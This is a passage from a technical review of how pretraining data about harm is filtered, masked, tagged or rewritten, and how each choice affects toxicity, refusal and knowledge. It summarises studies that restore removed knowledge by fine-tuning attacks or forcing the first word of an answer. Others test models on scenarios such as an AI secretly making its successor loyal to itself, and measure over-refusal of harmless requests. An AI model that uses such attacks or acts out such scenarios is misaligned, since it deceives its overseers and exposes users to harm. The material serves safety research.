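| Pages that address the reader get more flags | The scorer mistakes direct address for hostility | Replace "you" with "they" |

None of these patterns proves that the scorer is faulty, since a hate site should get many flags and a long page has more room for harmful content. The checks help because they change one feature of a text without changing its stance.

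A large difference between groups may come from a few sites. In the June 2026 audit, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences about Central Americans, and the sexual word list matched 99.3% of them. Llama Guard flagged 26.2% of the sentences about other regions. Rates this close to 100% could mean that many of the sentences about Central Americans came from similar advertisements. The published tables don't break the results down by site, so readers can't check this.

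Group differences can also be severe. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's moderation service on 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic. It flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 non-toxic ones.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance found the bias against "you" in a recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which they tested on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. The model called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Safer-use leaflets and recovery advice also address the reader directly, so a scorer may wrongly flag them too, though the study didn't test them.

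An overall agreement score can hide this kind of bias. When Haiku and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, each flagged as many comments as the human raters did, Haiku agreed with the raters slightly more (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising deeper in a thread, where people say "you" more often, while the raters' and Gemma's labels showed it falling. A developer choosing by kappa would have picked Haiku, even though its errors were more misleading.

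## Deciding what to do with flagged text

After an audit has measured how often a scorer is right, the developer has to decide what to do with the pages the scorer flags. The simplest choice is to drop them. The developer can also keep a flagged passage in the corpus and either edit it or leave it unchanged and treat it differently during training.

Training uses each token twice. The model first learns to predict the token from the text before it, then uses the token as context for predicting the text after it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the target role and the context role. Dropping a passage removes it from both roles, but other actions can change one role without changing the other.

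### Five actions on one news paragraph

Here is an invented news paragraph that quotes abuse:

"The meeting opened with news that the harvest was the best in ten years. Councillor Harl then said, 'Velnians are vermin. They should be out by winter.' The mayor called this a lie and pointed out that Velnian carpenters had rebuilt the school."

Suppose that a scorer flags Harl's two sentences.

| Action | What the model receives | What it learns to predict |
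|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cut the span | "The meeting opened with news that the harvest was the best in ten years. The mayor called this a lie and pointed out that Velnian carpenters had rebuilt the school." | The text that is left |
| Mask the loss on the span | The full paragraph | Everything except Harl's two sentences |
| Tag it | The full paragraph and a warning marker | The full paragraph and, in some methods, the marker |
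| Rewrite it | "The meeting opened with news of a good harvest. Councillor Harl then said hurtful things about the Velnians, and the mayor defended them." | The new version |

Cutting the span makes a true report false. The mayor now seems to deny that the harvest was good, and the carpenters are an odd reason to deny it. The cut also removes the claim he actually denied, so the model can't learn from this paragraph how people answer it.

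Replacing the quotation with a visible marker would at least separate the mayor's answer from the text about the harvest. Rathi and Radford tried such a marker for single tokens. They also tried loss masking, which leaves the context intact.

### Masking the loss with SLUNG

Wang and colleagues call their masking method Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. Each token xᵢ has a label lᵢ, which is 1 for high-risk tokens and 0 for the rest. If p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives the token after reading everything before it, training minimises this loss:

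L = −Σᵢ [ lᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) · log p(xᵢ) ]

Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, −log p(xᵢ), which falls as the model makes the correct token more probable. The function f sets the treatment of high-risk tokens, and the paper tests two versions:

Masked: f(xᵢ) = 0

Unlikelihood: f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ))

Suppose the model gives "vermin" a probability of 0.9 after "Velnians are". The ordinary loss is 0.11, and training pushes the probability slightly higher. The masked loss is 0, so this token's loss doesn't change the probability. The unlikelihood loss is 2.30, and training pushes the probability down sharply.

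In both versions, the model can still use the high-risk tokens to predict later ones. Representing what Harl said helps the model predict that the mayor "called this a lie", and training improves that representation even though it never rewards the model for producing Harl's words.

Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. From a late checkpoint, they repeated roughly the last four billion tokens of its training, replacing some documents with the 212 million tokens of Reddit text that *Dolma*'s toxicity filter had rejected. In the masked version, they ignored the loss on every sentence that the filter's classifier scored above 0.0001. In the unlikelihood version, they penalised only sentences scored above 0.99 and trained normally on the rest, because penalising the doubtful ones slightly damaged the model.

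To measure how toxic each model's output was, they had it continue 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored the results with Perspective. To measure recognition of toxicity, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to separate toxic from non-toxic comments in Civil Comments.

| Training on the added Reddit text | Toxicity of output | Recognition of toxicity |
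|---|---|---|
| None (original OLMo) | Lowest | Worst |
| Only the non-toxic sentences | Below ordinary training on everything | No improvement |
| Everything, with the ordinary loss | Highest by a clear margin | Better than the original |
| Masked or unlikelihood SLUNG | Below ordinary training on everything | Best |

The pattern held over three runs of each method and after instruction tuning. But penalising toxic Reddit comments evidently made the unlikelihood version somewhat worse at predicting harmless ones too. Its perplexity on harmless Reddit text, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked version.

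The labels come from a sentence classifier that doesn't account for who is speaking, so SLUNG as tested also masks quoted abuse. This does little damage in the news paragraph, because the mayor's reply is a separate sentence. But in "'Velnians are vermin' was a lie in my grandmother's day and is a lie now", the quotation and the rebuttal share a sentence. The masked version would not train the model to write the rebuttal, and the unlikelihood version would train it not to.

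The experiment couldn't have detected this problem. Perspective often gives high toxicity scores to text that quotes hate to denounce it, so a model that had stopped quoting abuse would look safer. The probe only tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell a slur from a report of one.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the loss could be real. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. When asked about an author by name, the masked model used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.5% for the original model, which tended to copy names from the question. The masked model wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject. It still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary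 fine-tuning. A developer may want a model to avoid copyrighted names like this, but a model that avoided quoted insults in the same way might be unable to tell a user what Harl said, even with the article in its prompt.

### Tagging flagged text

Tagging leaves the flagged text unchanged and adds a warning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues inserted a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in each flagged passage. The number of markers was 5% of the passage's length in tokens, which worked better than 3% or 10%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns to predict the marker along with the words, so it becomes more likely to predict the marker near harmful text.

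SafeBeam, a method for generating text, uses that expectation. At each step, it compares several possible continuations of an answer by checking how probable the marker would be as the next token after each one. It discards the half where the marker is most probable and keeps the most likely of the remaining continuations.

The drawback of tagging is that the model is still trained to predict the abusive text, so it learns to produce it. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to control tags in general and say it matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can generate text without SafeBeam.

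Tags also spread the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer tags news reports that quote abuse, the model learns to expect the marker in such reports, and SafeBeam will steer away from writing them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tags hazardous sentences in biology text, describes how tagging too broadly spreads refusal to harmless material and tagging too narrowly leaves hazardous material untagged. A developer whose scorer has separate fields for endorsed and quoted harm could use a different marker for each. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a suitable mechanism that replaces a single good-or-bad tag with many features and supplies them through a separate channel that the text can't alter.

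Yuan and colleagues compared masking wrong tokens with marking them. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a corpus with plausible but wrong ones and gave the training program their exact positions. Masking the loss on the wrong tokens undid none of the damage to the model's predictions, while marking them in the input undid about 40%. Masking failed because the model still learned to rely on the wrong tokens as context. The result shows that masking a passage doesn't prevent any harm it does as context. It doesn't show that tagging harmful text works better than masking it, because an accurate quotation of abuse isn't an error in this sense, and the purpose of SLUNG is to use such text as context.

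A marker may not completely contain bad behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belonged to a special "quarantine" setting, then fine-tuned it on risky advice labelled with that setting. On other kinds of task, without the label, it misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that hadn't learned what the label meant. But prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought some of the behaviour back, and the method didn't work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one. An ordinary written instruction during fine-tuning did as well or better. Although the study tested later training rather than web pages, its results are a reason to test a tag with prompts that imitate the tagged text.

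### Rewriting flagged text

Rewriting can range from changing a few words to producing a different document. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, aimed for the smallest change that makes a text acceptable. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. Average toxicity, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.19 to 0.13. A small model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages answered 92% of factual questions drawn from the originals. That figure probably overstates how much information the rewriting preserved, because the same prompt that rewrote the messages also picked out the facts for the questions, so a fact that Gemini overlooked could be missing from both the rewrites and the questions.

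A small change to the news paragraph might replace the direct quotation with "Councillor Harl then compared Velnians to vermin and said they should be out by winter." This keeps the claim and the speaker, so the mayor still has a statement to deny.

The main obstacle to rewriting is the compute it requires. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset could take up to about a third of the compute needed to train a model the same size as the rewriting model on that dataset. A smaller rewriting model would need less, and the developer can reuse the rewritten text in later training runs.

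Maini and colleagues changed much more. They used Llama 3.1 8B to produce over 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, in forms such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations, mostly for an imagined audience of middle-school students. For the worst pages (4 or 5 on their 0-to-5 scale), they had a model write dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

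### The lynching postcard

The paper's example of rewriting starts from the web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth. The original caption gives the place and year and describes the bodies of three Black victims, two hanging and one lying below. It adds that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States.

In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent says that the picture is sad, that some people in the country once did "very hurtful things" to others, and that this was often connected to racism and a lack of understanding.

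The rewrite has advantages. It condemns the killings, which the bare caption doesn't, and names racism as a cause. It also removes the page's menu text and shows a model how an adult might talk to a child about an atrocity.

But the published excerpt leaves out the place (Duluth), the year (1920), the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The most serious omission is that people bought and sent pictures of these murders as souvenirs. This shows that many of them approved, which "a lack of understanding" describes poorly. The rest of the conversation may restore some of these details, but a model given only the excerpt couldn't answer a question about what happened in Duluth.

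The caption probably didn't need rewriting. It documents a crime in neutral words and contains no usable detail, so a scorer with separate fields for stance and detail would have let it through.

Some of the vagueness probably comes from the prompts, which require every sentence to be safe when read in isolation and every sensitive idea to have an explanation before or after it. A direct quotation such as "They should be out by winter" can meet the second requirement but not the first, even if the next sentence clearly condemns it. The rewriting model therefore has to paraphrase the quotation or put the condemnation in the same sentence. A corpus rewritten this way will contain few passages in which one person says something hateful and another answers in the next sentence. Models need such passages to learn that later text can reject a quotation.

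The rule does help when the training program cuts a document between a quotation and its rebuttal, because neither piece then contains bare abuse. Maini and colleagues adopted it because rewrites from their earlier prompts had left out important details, and they report that the version with this rule preserved more facts. They don't report how many facts survived, but a developer could measure this by writing questions from the original pages and checking whether the rewritten pages still answer them.

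### Which treatments made the model safer

Maini and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Both figures come from models with 1.7 billion parameters, measured after instruction tuning and some further training on harmless maths problems. The first version of the paper gives the rates at each stage, with 8.3% as the last figure:

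| Stage | Standard pretraining | Treated data | Treated data and SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Nearly half of the headline improvement therefore depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary text generation, attack success fell only to 23.0%.

The tags seem to work better when they are introduced early in training. A model that had standard pretraining and was trained on the tags only during instruction tuning ended at about 30%. However, that model apparently also wasn't trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the gap between 30% and 8% doesn't measure the effect of early tagging alone.

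Maini and colleagues also added the other treatments one at a time and measured attack success after the maths training. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, gives a rough idea of what happened to the models' knowledge:

| Pretraining text | Attack success | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 33.0% |
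| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Plus moral-education articles | 23.0% | 33.3% |

The paper says moral education brought the largest gain, but its numbers don't support this. Adding rewritten pages reduced attack success by 10.2 percentage points and adding refusals reduced it by 8.5, while moral education reduced it by only 2.1. The text gives the final attack success rate as 20.0% instead of 23.0%, but even then the gain from moral education would be the smallest.

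Dropping every page that scored above 0 made the model less safe, which is a reason not to assume that cleaner data is safer. Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, likewise found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe. But dropping every page above 0 also removed mild swearing, casual medical advice and probably much discussion of harm, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer dropped only endorsement.

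The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, in which a model should refuse harmful requests. Some of their 8.5 points may come from practice at refusing, which a developer could provide without flagged pages. The paper doesn't compare them with refusals written from scratch.

The evidence on factual knowledge is mixed. TriviaQA accuracy was about two points lower with the treatments than with raw text, although the average over nine tests hardly changed. In the follow-up by Sam and colleagues, a model trained with the treatments from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, and one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. Neither result shows whether a model retains the details that rewriting removes from pages like the one about Duluth.

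The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but a test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no loss. The chart for that test compares only standard and safety pretraining. It has no separate result for SafeBeam, which the 8.4% figure depends on. Sam and colleagues did test SafeBeam and found that starting the treatments earlier modestly increased refusals of ordinary requests, although a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful.

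They also found that the best time to start the treatments depends on how the model will generate text. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. With ordinary generation, the models were usually safer when the treatments started after 20% or 60% of the training tokens.

### Choosing an action by stance and usable detail

The evidence for dropping flagged text is stronger for dangerous knowledge than for hateful attitudes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can durably remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't seem to respond the same way. Developers can also combine filtering with a penalty like SLUNG's unlikelihood loss. In *DETER*, which used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, a filtered model needed only 0.10 million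 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. With active suppression during pretraining, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as much but still very little for a determined attacker.

These are reasonable default actions:

| Stance | No usable detail | Partial detail | Enough detail to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Keep | Keep, except for weapons | Replace the detail with a visible marker |
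| Neutral | Keep | Keep, except for weapons | Replace the detail, or drop the page if little else is left |
| Unclear | Keep, and have people check a sample | Replace the detail | Drop |
| For | Mask if the page answers it, otherwise tag or drop | Drop | Drop |

Documents with partial detail about weapons should get the same treatment as those with enough detail to act on, because a model could combine fragments from many pages. A warning about a dangerous drug dose shouldn't count as usable detail. Masking is a poor choice for recipes because the model still receives every step as context and may learn from later text that refers back to the steps.

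Masking also has no advantage over dropping a document that endorses harm from beginning to end, because the model learns no more from a document if the training program ignores the loss on every token. A developer could instead add a short critical comment after the document and train the model to predict only the comment. This would combine SLUNG with the comments that Minder and colleagues added to flagged pages, but the combination needs testing. Tagging is an alternative if the developer controls how the model generates text. For a model with open weights, dropping the document is safer.

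The news paragraph about Harl is neutral and contains no usable detail, so under the table's rules it should stay unchanged. Any of the five actions would make it less informative or teach the model something misleading about it.

The developer should also consider how often the scorer is wrong. In the earlier example with a precision of 54%, dropping every flagged page would remove 20,450 pages that don't endorse harm. Masking or tagging those pages would do less damage and be easy to reverse, because the original words stay in the corpus. Before cutting, dropping or rewriting any text, the developer should store the originals so it can restore wrongly flagged text once it has a better scorer.

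## Checking what a model learns from text about harm

A developer who has dropped, masked, tagged or rewritten flagged text still has to find out how that changed the model. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in how the developer treated the flagged text, and compare them. The comparison needs more than one score, because the same treatment can improve one ability and damage another.

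| What to measure | How | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Have the model, or a probe on its internal numbers, sort harmful texts from harmless ones | Leaving out rebuttals and reports, so that a model that reacts to the subject passes |
| Producing harm | Let the model continue neutral and provocative openings, then score the results | Scoring with a tool that flags quoted abuse |
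| Knowing facts | Ask about the removed subject and about neighbouring ones | Using questions that a model can answer by guessing |
| Refusing well | Send harmful and harmless requests on the same subject | Counting only the refusals of harmful requests |

Guessing strategies can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test well above chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions on biology that could be misused. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

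### What toxicity filtering costs

Researchers noticed early that toxicity filters have side effects. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, on the cultural biases of content moderation. They also cite the Welbl paper on damage to dataset quality.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on text filtered for toxicity at several strengths. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The loss of abusive text would explain this if a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it. But the filter, Perspective, often flags rebuttals, so it probably removed many of those too. The experiment can't show whether losing the abuse or losing the rebuttals made the models worse at identifying toxicity.

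Other treatments seem to avoid this drawback. Sam and colleagues trained models on rewritten and tagged text, and the models separated harmful examples from safe ones more cleanly when the treatment started earlier in pretraining.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a developer should add toxic text to training data. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, which made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

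Their reasoning starts from the way models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, the features that were rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and adding more examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, pushing a model away from it may therefore disturb other features too.

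The larger models behaved roughly as this predicts. Probes trained to detect toxicity were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan than in the one with none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the model became very good at the task. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. These are average toxicity scores from Perspective, from 0 to 100, on prompts from two test sets:

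| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
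| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering became less effective again when 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data.

Strong steering makes the 4chan model look better than it is, because it also damaged that model's predictions of ordinary text more (a loss of 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model). It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under medium steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model had a lower loss (2.65 against 2.72) and lower toxicity on both test sets. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean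 one, a difference that could be due to chance.

4chan differs from C4 in subject, vocabulary and style as well as stance. The results are therefore of limited use to anyone building a stance scorer. They are a good reason not to assume that a corpus should contain no toxic text, but they don't show that endorsement was what helped. A corpus in which articles quoting and answering 4chan made up ten per cent of the text might have worked as well, or better.

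### Removing medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford tried to remove one subject, medicine, while keeping its nearest neighbour, biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.

One study compared dropping whole documents with two ways of filtering individual medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but excludes them from the training loss. Removal also excludes them from the loss, and replaces each one with a marker.

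Filtering tokens spares harmless text and can also catch fragments, which a model can learn from too. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages. The pair used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and kept 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that all of "insert the catheter" gets the label and not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier that needs little compute on these labels. It reads the text in both directions because only the context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term.

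They measured the effect by how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text equally badly. At the largest model size, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute used for the document-filtered model, and less than 1/7,000 of that used for the model with tokens removed. Both gaps widened with model size. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medicine.

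The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology, with no measurable loss in other sciences or the humanities. The token-filtered models were also correct far less often when answering health questions in their own words, by a factor of ten according to the paper's text and up to twenty according to a chart caption. They gave false answers, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", rather than saying that they didn't know.

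Filtering was also harder to reverse than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. An attacker who fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers needed 13 times as much text to restore the token-removal model as to restore the unlearned one, but only 1.5 times as much to restore the document-filtered model.

A model that would otherwise invent medical answers should decline to give them, so Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new questions, the model trained with tokens removed declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining notably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The model trained with loss masking, another form of token filtering, declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered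 model, so the advantage comes from removing tokens rather than from token filtering in general.

### Why toxicity behaves differently

Filtering medical text out of the training data made refusals more accurate, while filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford think this is because the two tasks require different distinctions. To refuse medical questions, a model only needs to tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in other text. For example, a corpus without hateful pages still contains "vermin" because pest controllers use the word, but a model trained on that corpus won't have seen people apply it to their neighbours.

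They tested this by using probes to separate neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models did worse at this than the unfiltered one, although the larger filtered models could tell medicine from everything else about as well as it could. That fits the explanation, since the filter had removed both subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues instead distinguish precise facts from dispositions such as toxicity, which a model can express without any particular knowledge. When they tested the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on safer text, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones. Both accounts may be right, but neither team ran the obvious test, which would be to filter a body of knowledge and a disposition from the same corpus and compare the results.

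The 7,000-fold figure doesn't support filtering hateful tokens, because a few surrounding words are usually enough to tell whether a token is medical but often not enough to tell the writer's stance.

### Weapons knowledge, where stance hardly matters

One WMDP-Bio question asks which attributes make a bioterrorist agent effective. A model could learn the same answer from a public-health lecture or a terrorist's manual. The word list for *Deep Ignorance* came from biology papers, which presumably don't endorse bioterrorism. A filter that kept every text opposed to bioterrorism would have kept most of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove.

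The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored at chance when they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and showed no apparent loss of other knowledge. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood.

The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. They did well on questions about a paper when they were also given its abstract. A developer whose model can search the web should therefore test it with the relevant pages in the prompt.

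In another experiment, the same team had Claude rewrite the biology papers to contain false information and trained models on the result. They hoped to replace what the models knew with errors, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

Anthropic's experiment on filtering out weapons information also did not account for stance. The filtered model scored about two-thirds as far above chance as the unfiltered model, but the questions again came from WMDP, so some of that margin may come from test-taking skill.

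Chen and colleagues found that a better test score didn't mean a better filter. They compared six classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they added it as a second step after the small model. The combination slightly increased weapons knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data. They suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones in the test. A developer should therefore train a small model on each candidate scorer's output before choosing one.

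### Whether depiction teaches behaviour

Attitudes and conduct are harder to study than facts, and the largest experiment on them concerns stories about AI. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and then asked them questions. Each question put the model in the role of an AI assistant choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles, they generated thousands of documents showing an AI in a similar situation. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. They generated none for another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks.

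| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents showing well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the effect of the documents about misaligned AI was small and did not carry over. After the same assistant training, the model trained on the documents about misaligned AI even made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. The harm lasted only in other versions, which were trained on these documents late in pretraining or just after it.

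Removing discussion of AI from the training text cut harmful choices by 14 to 18 points. Much of what people write about dangerous AI, in safety research and in science fiction, is a warning, so this is some evidence that depiction can teach behaviour without endorsement. But the word lists used to filter the text also removed plenty of neutral writing, so the warnings may not be responsible.

Many of the documents that helped showed an AI considering the harmful option, explaining what was wrong with it and choosing the other. A scorer that reacts to the subject would have flagged them. The characters' actions seem to have mattered more than the subjects, but Tice and colleagues didn't vary the author's attitude. A story in which an AI deceives its makers counts as a misaligned document whether the narrator is appalled or approves.

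### Unsafe answers from safe text

Removing every harmful document wouldn't be enough if models can work out harmful answers from the rest. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an artificial world of invented facts about drugs and their effects. The only harmful statements in it are those that start from a bad outcome and name a drug that causes it. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, while "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful because it answers a poisoner's question.

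They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused direct harmful requests. Writing the first word of the answer for the model and fine-tuning it on harmless examples were more revealing attacks.

| Treatment of the text | First-word attack succeeds | Fine-tuning attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
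| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a bad outcome removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed and safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Even after the harmful statements were removed, the model could still reverse the side effects. Removing the side effects too prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The safety labels in the last row are short verdicts inserted throughout the training text, and the model learns to write such verdicts about its own answers. Accuracy with these labels was 75%.

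Rewriting the statements worked less well than deleting them. Each rewritten statement called the outcome dangerous but still named the drug and its effect. Disapproval doesn't remove usable detail, which is a good reason to record the two in separate fields. The experiment's world is far simpler than medicine, though, and facts that read equally well in both directions are the easiest to reverse.

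Real models show a milder version of the problem. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions unrelated to safety, and the model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. A document harm scorer can't prevent this, since the data contained nothing for it to flag.

### Experiments that changed the framing

None of the pretraining experiments above compares versions of web pages that endorse a harm with versions of the same pages that condemn it. Four studies come closer, but each falls short in a different way.

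Enkhbayar (2025) ran the most direct check in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on code with security holes. One model's training data presented the code as correct, and another's included warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The training data for other models only described the holes or mentioned them in passing, for instance in news reports and fiction.

| Training examples | Answers containing insecure code |
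|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references | 23.3% |

The warnings clearly didn't stop the model from learning to write the code. Enkhbayar also treats warned and unwarned examples as equivalent, but the results are too imprecise to show that. All the rates are multiples of 1/30, so each is probably based on 30 answers, which gives the 6.7-point gap a margin of error of about 20 points. Every answer from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning. The model had arguably learned the disapproval along with the code, and the test counted this as a failure. That may be fair for insecure code, which works whatever the comment above it says, but it would be a mistake for hate speech, because a model that writes "'Velnians are vermin' is a lie" has learned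 the right thing.

Among pretraining studies, Minder and colleagues come closest to checking what a model learns from text about harm. They trained models on the same documents with or without added comments on values, and half of the commented text was harmless. At three billion parameters, every model trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better than both the ordinary model and the one that learned nothing from harmful pages.

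In their smaller experiments, first-person comments brought the models closer to the values the team wanted, perhaps because the later assistant training was also in the first person. Third-person comments, and summaries in place of comments, brought them almost no closer. Disapproval alone therefore seems not to be enough, and an ordinary article that condemns a massacre in the third person may do less to instill those values than these results suggest.

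*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the framing in the prompt without changing the model's training. When the prompt contained harmful financial advice, 0% of answers were misaligned under a neutral framing, compared with 66.4% when the framing called for imitation. For sports advice, the figures were 1.6% and 53.9%. The paper points out that instruction-following alone would produce the same pattern.

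O'Brien, Young and colleagues also changed the framing, using a quarantine label. They trained a model on 300 million tokens that tied unsafe behaviour to the label, mixed with 300 million tokens of ordinary text. The label later confined some of the bad behaviour to the setting it marks, but it doesn't express an opinion of what happens there.

### The missing experiment

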